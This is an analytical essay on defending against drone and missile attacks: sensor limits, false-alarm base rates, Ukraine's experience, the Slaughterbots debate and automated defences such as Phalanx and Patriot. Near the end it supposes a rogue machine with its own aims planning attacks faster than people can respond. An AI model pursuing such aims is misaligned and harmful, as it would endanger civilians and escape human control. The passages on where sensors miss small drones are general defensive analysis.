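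Repair matters when an attack continues for weeks. Suppose an electricity grid has 20 substations and can do without four of them. If a rogue weapon wrecks one a week and each repair takes three weeks, about three are out of action at any time, and the grid keeps working. If each repair takes six weeks, about six are out of action, and the grid fails. Halving the repair time reduces the number out of action as much as stopping half the attacks would. Substations can be repaired quickly if spare parts are in stock, but deaths can't be reversed.

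A modern economy may also be less fragile than its machines. The National Interest's *Three Arguments Against the Democratization of Destruction* argues that wealth has become harder to destroy as it has shifted from physical infrastructure to information, which exists in scattered networks and in people's heads. Cheap communication also makes lost suppliers easier to replace. These points are a fair answer to predictions of general collapse, although networks still need electricity. Schneier's essay, also published as *Our Security Models Will Never Work*, concedes that society usually wins because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, but he doubts this will last as technology gives attackers more power.

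The most important remedy for the first-strike problem is a striking force that can survive the first blow. If a surprise attack gains the attacker no more than a war that both sides start, every payoff in Schelling's example except the one for peace becomes 0. Attacking is then never better than waiting, however suspicious either side is. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended such a force partly because it would reduce the danger of war starting by accident or from a false alarm. A country that can retaliate later has time to check whether an attack is real.

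Protecting such a force created its own problems. Bostrom describes how the United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air continuously, which was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Missile silos were harder to destroy, but a number large enough to guarantee retaliation could also threaten the other side with a first strike. Submarines worked better, because planners thought an attacker had practically no chance of destroying them all at once. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had reasonably secure forces, which many nuclear strategists credit with making the Cold War more stable.

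Schelling thought the US Navy should search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that the problem had no solution. A country whose submarines could not be found had no need to strike first, so he considered it reassuring for both sides to have some. His reasoning depends on governments controlling their submarines. If one went rogue with its missiles aboard, it would be among the hardest weapons to stop, because nobody could find it.

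## Finding the machine and having a defence where it strikes

A small drone is much easier to destroy than a missile submarine, but it can be almost as hard to find. Defenders use radar, radio receivers, microphones and cameras to look for small drones, but all of these have gaps that an attacker can use. After detecting a drone, defenders must still identify it and have something nearby that can stop it.

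### How sensors find small aircraft, and how they miss them

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure how far away an object is. Most armed forces already own radars. According to *Breaking the Shield* (Kallenborn and Plichta, 2024), these can detect most drones at long range but have trouble with low-flying ones.

Small size hides a drone from radar less than one might expect. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives the DJI Phantom, a popular small quadcopter, a cross-section roughly equal to that of a metal ball 8 centimetres across. But an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar can detect an aircraft that reflects 1,000 times as much as the Phantom only about 5.6 times as far away (the fourth root of 1,000). A radar that detects the larger aircraft at 100 kilometres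 should detect the Phantom at about 18.

Real radars can do far worse. The same paper cites tests by the UK Civil Aviation Authority in which standard airport radar could not reliably track such drones beyond 500 metres. Much of the shortfall probably comes from clutter, the unwanted echoes from ground, trees and buildings. Radars usually filter out clutter by detecting the change in frequency that movement causes, which works well for a jet but badly for a drone that flies no faster than a bird. Radar struggles to tell a hovering drone from a static object, according to *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

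Flying low makes the clutter worse and keeps the drone below the radar's horizon for longer. Over flat ground, a radar mounted ten metres up can detect an aircraft flying at 1,000 metres from about 140 kilometres away. If the aircraft descends to ten metres, that distance falls to about 26 kilometres, which leaves less time to respond. Hills and buildings shorten the distance further.

Radio-frequency scanners pick up the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot, and software can then compare these signals with a library of known models. The scanners are cheaper than radar, and Kallenborn and Plichta point out that scanners can find a drone before it takes off if it is already transmitting. But they can't detect a drone that doesn't transmit. An autonomous weapon needs no link to a pilot, and some piloted drones now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio.

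Microphones can detect radio-silent drones because propellers are noisy. Each blade pushes a pulse of air as it passes, so a two-bladed propeller that turns 100 times a second makes a tone at 200 hertz and others at multiples of that. Microphones transmit nothing, so they are hard for an enemy to find or jam. But they have a short range, and other noises can drown out the drone. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that used cheap microphones to recognise drones with 99% accuracy at up to 100 metres.

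Accuracy is lower near a front line. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, trained software on nine-second clips from Zvook, a Ukrainian maker of acoustic sensors. They tested it on recordings from combat zones, made in a season and in places absent from the training data. Portable microphones a metre off the ground also picked up speech, music and machinery. The software's F1 score, which combines the share of drones it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 78.6%, compared with 55.4% for existing methods. If those two shares were equal, it would still miss about one drone clip in five and about one alarm in five would be false, which is too many errors for a defence to rely on it alone.

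Cameras provide the most detail, including a drone's shape and whether it carries anything. They need a clear line of sight, which fog or rain can block. Infrared cameras work in darkness by detecting heat, but a small electric drone gives off little of it. A camera with enough zoom to recognise a distant drone covers only a small patch of sky, so another sensor usually has to point it in the right direction.

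Combining sensors closes many of these gaps, since fog does not affect radar and radio silence does not affect a microphone. It helps much less against a drone that has landed and switched off its motors. On radar the drone looks like any other stationary object, it makes no sound and does not need to transmit, and a camera can see it only if nothing blocks the view. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, warns that small autonomous drones could sit landed inside a city for days or weeks. Defenders would then have to search streets and buildings, much as they search for landmines.

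### Telling a hostile drone from a bird or a friend

Small drones are hard to pick out on radar because they are about the size of birds, which are very common. Radar can sometimes separate the two by the extra frequency shifts that flapping wings or spinning blades add to an echo. But *μDopplerTag* (2026) says this requires a fairly strong signal, which a small drone often doesn't provide.

Even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms if hostile drones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 harmless objects pass a sensor for every hostile drone, and that the sensor always detects the drone but also raises the alarm for 1% of the harmless objects. The defenders then get ten false alarms for every real one. If the sensor raised the alarm for only 0.1% of the harmless objects, half of the alarms would still be false.

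Test results also make equipment look better than it would be in service, where drones are much rarer. About one in twenty of the clips in Vilhurin and colleagues' final test contained a small drone. A microphone outside a power station might record for months without picking one up, and nearly all its alarms would then be false.

Defenders can require two different sensors to agree before raising an alarm. Suppose each detects 90% of hostile drones and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. Together they would wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless objects. In the example above, that is one false alarm for every ten hostile drones, so almost nine alarms in ten would be real. But the pair would detect only 81% of hostile drones, so defenders would miss nearly twice as many as with one sensor. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a large bird can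 fool both a radar and a camera.

Friendly aircraft are harder than birds to tell apart from a hostile drone, because they may be the same kind of machine. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. US officials said soon afterwards that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to the base at about the same time. Another early explanation was that it flew too low for them to detect. If they did mistake it for their own, better radar coverage alone would not have saved the soldiers.

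Danish soldiers may have made the opposite mistake in September 2025 by firing on a passenger plane. The country was on alert at the time after reports of drones near its airports. Orders to shoot sooner would make another Tower 22 less likely but an attack on an airliner more likely. Automating the decision does not remove this trade-off, since automated defences have also hit friendly aircraft.

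Armed forces try to avoid such mistakes by fitting their aircraft with transponders, radios that answer a coded question with a coded reply. But if a rogue weapon is one of the defenders' own machines that has malfunctioned or come under someone else's control, its transponder may still give the right reply. Defenders would then have to judge it by its behaviour, which may look normal until it attacks.

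### Covering every place worth attacking

Ukraine has shown that a country can afford to detect at least one kind of drone almost everywhere. That drone is the Shahed, a one-way attack drone designed in Iran and now also built by Russia. It has a loud engine and often flies too low for radar. Two Ukrainian engineers developed Sky Fortress, a network of microphones that sends a drone's position to soldiers with guns. The network had almost 10,000 sensors by July 2024, each costing less than $500, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). By January 2026 it had about 14,000, according to *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from NSATU, NATO's training and aid mission for Ukraine.

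A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* said that Ukraine's acoustic sensor network covered the whole country below 1,000 metres for less than €50 million. NSATU puts the price of a Patriot interceptor missile at $4 million to $10 million, so the same money would buy about five to fourteen of them. NSATU also reports that defenders using acoustic sensors once stopped 80 out of 84 drones (95%), though this was presumably one of their better results.

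The same method would be impractical against small, quiet drones. Spread evenly over Ukraine, 14,000 sensors would give one for every 43 square kilometres, which is enough only because people and microphones can detect a Shahed from kilometres away. If a microphone can detect a small drone only within 100 metres, it covers about 0.03 square kilometres, and the country would need at least 19 million of them. At $400 each, the lowest price NSATU gives, they would cost more than $7 billion.

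Kyiv alone would need about 27,000 microphones, costing about $11 million, which a large city could afford. But if each microphone gave one false alarm a month, the city would have about 900 a day. It would also need a defence within reach of every microphone that could stop a drone.

The coverage problem is a form of the many-to-one problem in which the attacker picks the place. Suppose a country has 100 places worth attacking and 1,000 interceptor drones, each of which can stop one attacker. If it spreads them evenly, each place gets ten. If the attacker then sends 50 drones to one place, 40 get through, even though the country owns 20 interceptors for every attacking drone. To stop the same attack at any of the places, it would need 5,000 interceptors.

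Warning time makes this less severe, because defenders can move to where the attack is heading. A Shahed may spend hours over Ukraine, while sensors pass its position to one mobile gun crew after another. The defenders then don't need a gun at every power station, but this works only if the drone makes a long flight over ground they are watching.

Ukraine deprived Russia of that warning on 1 June 2025, in an attack it called Spiderweb. Its agents had moved small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. Drivers took the lorries close to several air bases, the cabin roofs opened, and the drones flew out. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Russian air defences facing the border did not help, because the drones had crossed it by road.

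Ukraine's president said the attack used 117 drones, but the damage is less certain. An opinion piece in the Chicago Star repeats figures of $7 billion and more than 40 bombers, about a third of Russia's fleet, which match Ukraine's claims. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Even that is a serious loss, because the bombers went out of production long ago and Russia cannot quickly replace them (Small Wars Journal, 2025).

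These drones had human pilots, but an autonomous weapon in the back of a lorry would have been just as hard to find. Air bases should also be among the easier places to defend, because they are few, fenced, guarded and known to be targets. Less than two weeks later, Israel destroyed Iranian air defences with weapons its agents had planted inside Iran, according to the same Chicago Star piece.

Russia could have reduced the damage cheaply, since many of the bombers stood in the open and even simple hangars would have made them harder to hit. But shelters work best for a few valuable objects, and they would not protect people walking to work.

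Defenders could also look for the drones before launch. Commenters on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a version of Choussat's essay on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how well this would work. One argued that a large attack needs a lorry full of drones, which border guards can find more easily than a few drones hidden in a crate of tomatoes. Another answered that a determined group could bring the drones in a few at a time and load the lorry afterwards. A third thought that intelligence services would probably catch such a group, because they are good at uncovering plots that involve many people.

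The third commenter has a point about terrorist groups, which have to recruit, buy parts and test their weapons without anyone noticing. The argument is less reassuring about governments. Russia polices its population heavily and was at war with Ukraine, yet it still missed the lorries. Kallenborn and Plichta write that intelligence agencies can seldom find every drone threat, or find it early enough to strike first or prepare a defence.

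Gaps in coverage matter less against a drone that has merely malfunctioned, because it doesn't look for the weakest spot, as someone who had captured it or a machine with aims of its own would. It may well end up somewhere with good defences.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Campaigners and military analysts argued over defensive coverage in 2017 and 2018, years before Spiderweb. In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which the head of an arms company shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones against university students and members of the US Congress.

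The film drew millions of viewers. Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought its sales pitch was real, but Russia's ambassador to the UN talks in Geneva told him angrily that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that December in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) he called the film effective propaganda and a poor argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. His objection was to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

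- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or trap small drones. Even chicken wire, he said, could defeat the ones in the film. He proposed several layers of defence against the film's larger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the small ones in.

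Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. In the extracts that *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces, they argue that autonomy makes these weapons scalable, because a few people can launch almost any number if no weapon needs its own human supervisor. They doubt that governments or companies will quickly develop cheap, wide-area defences.

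They compared the problem with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few countries have had a stronger motive to find a countermeasure than Britain had then. Yet they wrote that after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than at the start.

Scharre closed the exchange that February with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), observing that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible. They disagreed about how governments, armies and terrorists would respond to it. They also meant different things by a defence. Scharre had shown that countermeasures to a small drone exist, while Russell and his co-authors were asking whether anyone could protect everybody with them, which is much harder.

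Later events mostly support Scharre's view that people would find defences. Ukraine now has interceptor drones that cost up to about $3,000 each, and one model shot down more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Events also support his remark about chicken wire. Nets now cover miles of Ukrainian road, and the hobby blog Naval Gazing (2025) rates them as cheap and quite effective, though they need maintenance and cover only a limited area.

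The record is more mixed on how quickly defences would arrive. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, but Ukraine did not have large numbers of interceptor drones until about 2025. British defences also took years to improve after the Blitz, though by the end of the summer of 1944 they were stopping most of the V-1 flying bombs aimed at London. Both sides can cite this history, because the defences did arrive, but only after bombing had killed tens of thousands of people.

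Shooting down 1.5% of attackers on each raid would help a defender even less against one-way drones than against bombers. Bomber crews had to return night after night, and at that rate a crew would have had about a 47% chance of surviving 50 sorties (0.985⁵⁰). A one-way drone flies only once, so the losses don't accumulate.

Russell and his co-authors were right about the scale of mass production. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* cites estimates that Russia builds 50,000 to 70,000 Shahed-type drones a year. It suggests that output of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, may be 30 times greater, or 1.5 to 2.1 million. But Russell and his co-authors had expected production to take off once the weapons became autonomous, and it took off while most small drones still had a human pilot. Governments also bought these drones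 mainly to fight other armies, so Scharre's doubt that governments would build them as weapons of mass destruction still stands.

Russell's side has the stronger argument about protecting whole populations. A few weeks before Scharre's article, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver published *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). He explained that military defences would not transfer easily to cities, because police can't fire lasers or bullets in a crowded street and a million-dollar system is far too expensive for most civilian places. He wanted governments to fund research into cheap defences that would annoy or injure a bystander rather than kill one.

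Turchin similarly argued in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) that a very good defence is possible only for a small group and a short time, because people can't stay in bunkers or basements indefinitely. Even so, he thought drone swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

Spiderweb fits this argument, since Russia failed to defend even a handful of its most important air bases. Ukraine's experience fits it too, since the country has had strong reason to protect its people from small drones but has managed to do so only in some places. Choussat (July 2026) adds that buildings block an interceptor's view and that defenders have to install nets in advance, so an attacker can plan around the nets.

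The best evidence on the other side concerns large, long-range drones. One LessWrong commenter says that Israel stopped all but one of the thousands of these drones fired at it in a year. The commenter gives no source, but even a somewhat lower rate would mean that a small, rich country can protect nearly everyone from that kind of weapon. It would not show that the country could protect them from drones launched a few streets away.

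Scharre's predictions about terrorist attacks have held up so far. He never thought governments could keep simple armed drones from terrorists, because hobby drones and AI software were already too common. In 2018 he cited 13 homemade drones that had attacked a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats that had attacked a Saudi-flagged tanker. He predicted larger attacks of this kind, with more autonomy, and more of them, but did not think they would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The Houthis in Yemen have since fired Shahed drones, but Choussat still treats a mass attack on a city as a future danger.

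The need for pilots may be part of the reason. According to the Ukrainian president, Spiderweb needed about as many operators as drones. The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used AI-controlled groups more than 100 times, but with only three to eight drones in each. Russell and his co-authors worried about thousands of weapons with no pilots, and nobody has yet had to defend a city against that.

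## How speed shortens the time to respond

A defender who has found a weapon still has to stop it before it arrives, and a faster weapon leaves less time to do so. A controller that decides quickly can also change the plan before the defenders have responded to the old one. A weapon can fly fast without deciding fast, or the reverse. A bullet, for example, flies very fast but makes no decisions.

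### The time budget

To find out how long a defender has, divide the distance at which it detects the weapon by the closing speed, which is how fast the gap between them shrinks. Identifying the weapon and deciding what to do use up part of that time. The rest is available for trying to stop it:

attempts = (detection range ÷ closing speed − time to identify and decide) ÷ time per attempt

The result has to be rounded down, because half an attempt stops nothing.

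Suppose, as an illustration, that a defender detects a drone 5 kilometres away, takes 10 seconds to identify it and decide what to do, and needs 15 seconds for each attempt to stop it, including a check on whether the attempt worked. A drone flying at 50 metres a second arrives after 100 seconds, which leaves 90 seconds, enough for six attempts. At 140 metres a second, it arrives after about 36 seconds, which leaves 26 seconds, enough for one attempt.

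Both speeds are realistic. The slower one, 180 km/h, is close to that of the propeller-driven drones Russia first fired at Ukraine (Mukhina, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, 2026). The faster one, about 500 km/h, is below the top speed of 600 km/h that StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) lists for Russia's jet-powered versions. Mukhina also reports that the newest model may reach 1,000 km/h. At that speed, the drone in the example would arrive after 18 seconds, too soon for even one complete attempt.

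The 140-metre-a-second drone is 2.8 times as fast as the other, but the defender gets only a sixth as many attempts to stop it. Part of the extra reduction comes from rounding down to whole attempts, and the rest comes from the ten seconds spent deciding, which take up a much larger share of a short flight. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the slow drone gets through less than one time in 1,000 and the fast one three times in ten.

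Against the fast drone, deciding faster would help less than detecting it earlier. Cutting the decision from ten seconds to five allows two attempts instead of one, but cutting it to zero adds no more. Detecting the drone at 10 kilometres instead of 5 allows four. These figures are for a defender with one launcher that fires one shot at a time, so a second launcher would also help.

Speed also leaves defences along the route less time to fire. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres can fire at a drone passing directly overhead for 4 kilometres of its flight. The slow drone covers that distance in 80 seconds and the fast one in 29.

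An interceptor drone must also catch its target. If it flies at 80 metres a second and misses a drone flying at 50, it can turn round and close the gap at 30 metres a second. If the target flies at 140, the interceptor can't catch it from behind, so it has to meet it head-on and probably gets a single chance.

### What Ukraine stops, by class of weapon

In Ukraine, faster drones get through more often. From 22 to 28 November 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down 871 of 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds (77%) and stopped 91% of slower drones, according to a General Staff statement quoted in Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that they failed to shoot down 255 jet-powered drones and failed to stop about 70 others. Jet-powered drones therefore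 made up 59% of the drones Russia launched that week and 78% of those Ukraine failed to stop.

Ballistic missiles are faster still. A rocket carries them to high altitude, and they fall steeply towards the target at several times the speed of sound. From September to late November 2026, Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The Ukrainian air force does not publish the number launched, but outside researchers estimated it at 331, which gives an interception rate of about 8%.

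These three rates do not measure the effect of speed alone, because the weapons also differ in other ways and Ukraine uses different defences against them.

Differences in counting probably explain little of the gap between 77% for the jets and 91% for the slower drones. The General Staff wrote that its forces had "shot down" the jets but used a broader word, which can include jamming, for the slower drones, so it may have left some jammed jets out of the count. But Ukraine reported shooting down or jamming 83% of all the week's drones, or about 1,586. The 871 jets shot down and 91% of the slower drones add up to almost exactly that number, so very few jammed jets could have been left out.

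The slower group also includes decoys and Gerberas, which are cheaper than Shaheds. Decoys could raise the rate if they are easy to jam, or lower it if defenders recognise them and sensibly let them go. The October figures exclude them, because the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives totals for Shaheds only. That month Ukraine stopped 66% of jet-powered Shaheds and 89% of conventional ones. The gap of 23 percentage points is wider than in November, so decoys can't be the main cause.

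Altitude probably matters more than speed. The jet-powered Shaheds can fly 7 to 10 kilometres up, out of reach of short-range defences, according to a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian jet Shaheds fly too high for short-range air defenses* (2026). Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, attributes their success against cheap interceptors to speed and altitude together. The published interception rates don't separate the two effects.

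Ukraine has therefore had to use scarcer weapons. Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that F-16 fighters were bringing down 40% of the jet-powered drones and that the fighters were short of air-to-air missiles. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, also quotes him as calling the 20% that still got through "a bloody awful situation". The share shot down had risen from about 55% in September to 80%. Nothing suggests that the drones slowed down in those months, so most of the rise must have come from better equipment and tactics.

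Ukraine stopped a larger share of Russia's jet-powered drones in October than in September, but this did not immediately reduce the damage because Russia launched more of them. About 1,200 of the 2,730 launched in September got through, compared with more than 1,300 of roughly 4,000 in October.

The 8% figure for ballistic missiles is weak evidence about the effect of speed, because the shortage of interceptors explains so much of it. The American Patriot is the only system Ukraine has that can stop these missiles, and Ukraine has too few Patriot batteries and interceptors, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). That autumn, President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot missiles a month. Russia was firing about 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month, if the outside estimate is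 right. Even if every one of those 12 Patriot missiles had hit, they would have stopped only about 10% of the Russian missiles.

Kyiv blames the Pentagon for holding up missiles that European allies have paid for. In *Ukraine still lacks the Pentagon's approval for missiles against Russian ballistic strikes*, Zoria (2026) reported on 4 December that NATO denies anything is blocked. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran had also used up many interceptors, and the Associated Press estimated that the American stock of Patriot missiles had fallen by at least 65%.

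A well-supplied Patriot force has done far better against missiles that are easier to intercept. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that they intercepted eight and probably the ninth. It noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow, so this doesn't show that a full Patriot battery would do as well against Russian ones.

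Speed is a large part of why Ukraine is short of interceptors. UNITED24 Media's *Why Are Russian Ballistic Missiles So Hard for Ukraine to Stop?* explains that a cruise missile can be hard to detect, but a wide range of weapons can bring it down once it is spotted. Almost none of those weapons work against a ballistic missile. The defender then depends on a single type of interceptor that few factories make, and the attacker only has to fire more missiles than the defender has interceptors. Vivdych (2026) similarly argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that Ukraine's missiles can still shoot down jet-powered drones, but that these drones threaten the cheap defences that make it affordable to stop drones in large numbers.

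### Why defenders automate

When a weapon is fast enough, a person can't respond in time. Suppose a missile flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second towards a warship whose last defence is a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres. The missile crosses that distance in five seconds. Nobody can recognise it, decide to fire, aim and correct the aim that quickly, so navies give the whole job to a machine.

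The best-known example is the Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun on many American and allied warships. Its own radar searches the sky around the ship, and a computer works out whether each object the radar detects is heading for the ship fast enough to be a threat. If so, the gun turns towards it and fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can measure how far the bullets are missing by and correct the aim. When the target is destroyed, the gun looks for another. The crew choose the settings and switch on automatic mode beforehand, and nobody approves the individual shots after that.

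Leaving automatic mode off can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired, and 37 sailors died. But using automatic mode has dangers too. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, mistook the chaff for a target and fired, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

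Similar automation has spread to drone defence on land. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (November 2026) linked to a report that private air defence groups had destroyed more than 60 targets with automated turrets. This brings a naval problem onto land, where there are more bystanders and more friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

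A Patriot battery covers a much larger area than a ship's gun, so it has more time to respond but also more chances to make a mistake. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computers classify them, for example as aircraft or missiles, predict where the missiles will land and show every object as an icon on the operators' screen. The battery also queries the transponders on friendly aircraft, as MIT Technology Review describes. The operators can require their own approval for each launch or put the battery in automatic mode, in which it fires unless they stop it.

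Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classed a British Tornado as a missile homing in on radar and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who investigated the incidents, counts 11 occasions on which American Patriot units fired (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007). Friendly aircraft were the target in two of them, or 18%.

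Patriots shot down coalition aircraft on only two of about 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. But there were several thousand friendly flights for each of the nine enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate per flight produced two shootings. For the same reason, a drone sensor gives mostly false alarms when hostile drones are rare. The Patriots' false alarms killed people because they led directly to missile launches.

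The Defense Science Board found that several failures had combined. The coded identification system performed "very poorly", as the forces already knew from exercises. Data links were so weak that a battery could be almost alone, without other radars' data on the same aircraft. The operating procedure was also largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust it. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but the design was wrong for a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights.

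Hawley's account suggests that having a person at the controls is not enough. The Patriot crews were supposed to supervise the system, but they had neither the knowledge nor the time to question its classifications. Tests had shown years earlier that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and nobody taught the crews about it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley says the Patriot community's culture stressed reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". He doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, who did what the army had trained them to do.

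An early army briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), recommended operating the batteries manually and added that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, along with better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors are particularly useful because they save time. Commanders decide in advance where a battery must not fire automatically, so the crew doesn't have to work it out in the last few seconds. But an enemy who learns where the corridors are can use them too.

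Manual control is practical when attacks are light. In the earlier example, a defender who takes 25 seconds to decide instead of ten still gets five attempts at the slow drone but none at the fast one. Ukraine is in a harder position than the coalition was in 2003, because it faces heavy attacks by fast weapons while its own fighters hunt drones in the same sky. Its ground defences must react quickly without shooting down its F-16s.

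### Could automated forces escalate before anyone can stop them?

A mistaken shot by an automatic defence may kill a few people, but some analysts worry about a larger accident, in which the automated forces of two countries react to each other and turn an error into a battle before anyone understands what is happening. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% at their lowest point before they recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators then tightened the rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can stop two armies from fighting.

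Whether an officer can stop an automated exchange before it escalates depends partly on how long the weapons take to arrive. Suppose that each side's computers respond to the other's actions in one second and that an officer needs a minute to notice a mistake and intervene. If the responses are radio jamming or cyberattacks, which take effect almost at once, the two sides could exchange up to 60 responses before the officer acts. If each response is a drone that has to fly 10 kilometres at 50 metres a second, the first one takes 200 seconds to arrive, and the officer can still call it back if its radio link works. Fast missiles fired at short range would arrive before the officer could intervene, so fast automated decisions are most dangerous when the weapons are also fast.

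Something like the first step of such an exchange happened in 2003 between forces on the same side. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their crews had mistaken for threats, and the Defense Science Board describes a case in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile system. The exchange went no further because both forces had the same commanders, who could resolve the mistakes afterwards.

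There are good reasons to doubt that automation alone would start a war. Warships have carried automatic guns for more than 40 years, and the guns' mistakes have not started one. The Phalanx, one of these guns, can shoot only at nearby targets, so even a serious malfunction wouldn't hit enemy territory. Governments can also leave the most dangerous decisions to people. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

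Automatic defences may even make a crisis safer. A captain who trusts the ship's guns to stop a missile can wait to see whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, when he or she might otherwise feel obliged to shoot first. In Schelling's example, a good defence would raise the level of suspicion at which attacking makes sense.

This reassurance applies to defences that shoot down incoming weapons. It is much weaker for systems that would strike back automatically, which militaries are under pressure to build. Because Ukraine can't stop most ballistic missiles in flight, it is trying to destroy the launchers inside Russia before they fire. That makes sense for a country already at war. But if two countries were not yet fighting, an automated system that attacked launchers on warning would respond to a false alarm by firing missiles into the other country's territory.

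In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov had only minutes, but that was enough time to consider whether the attack made sense. A system with authority to retaliate in seconds would need to make that judgement itself.

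### An attacker that plans faster than people

An attacker that plans very quickly could gain an advantage even before the defender detects a weapon. Human staffs need hours or days to study the results of one attack and prepare another. A rogue machine with its own aims, or a person using a capable AI, might do the same work in seconds.

A machine that plans attacks thousands of times faster than people would not attack thousands of times more often, because the drones must still be loaded, moved and flown. Suppose that a human staff takes 12 hours to plan an attack, and that this physical work takes another 12. If a machine cuts the planning to one second, it can attack every 12 hours instead of every 24, and planning even faster gains it almost nothing. LeCun's remark that physics limits even the most intelligent machine is a strong point here.

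Doubling the pace of attacks could still be enough to beat a slow defender. If the defenders need 18 hours to move their guns after an attack, they can be ready in time when attacks come every 24 hours, but not when they come every 12. At the faster pace, the next attack comes while the guns are on the road or still where the attacker last saw them. The defenders could shorten the 18 hours with their own planning software, but crews would still have to drive the guns to new positions.

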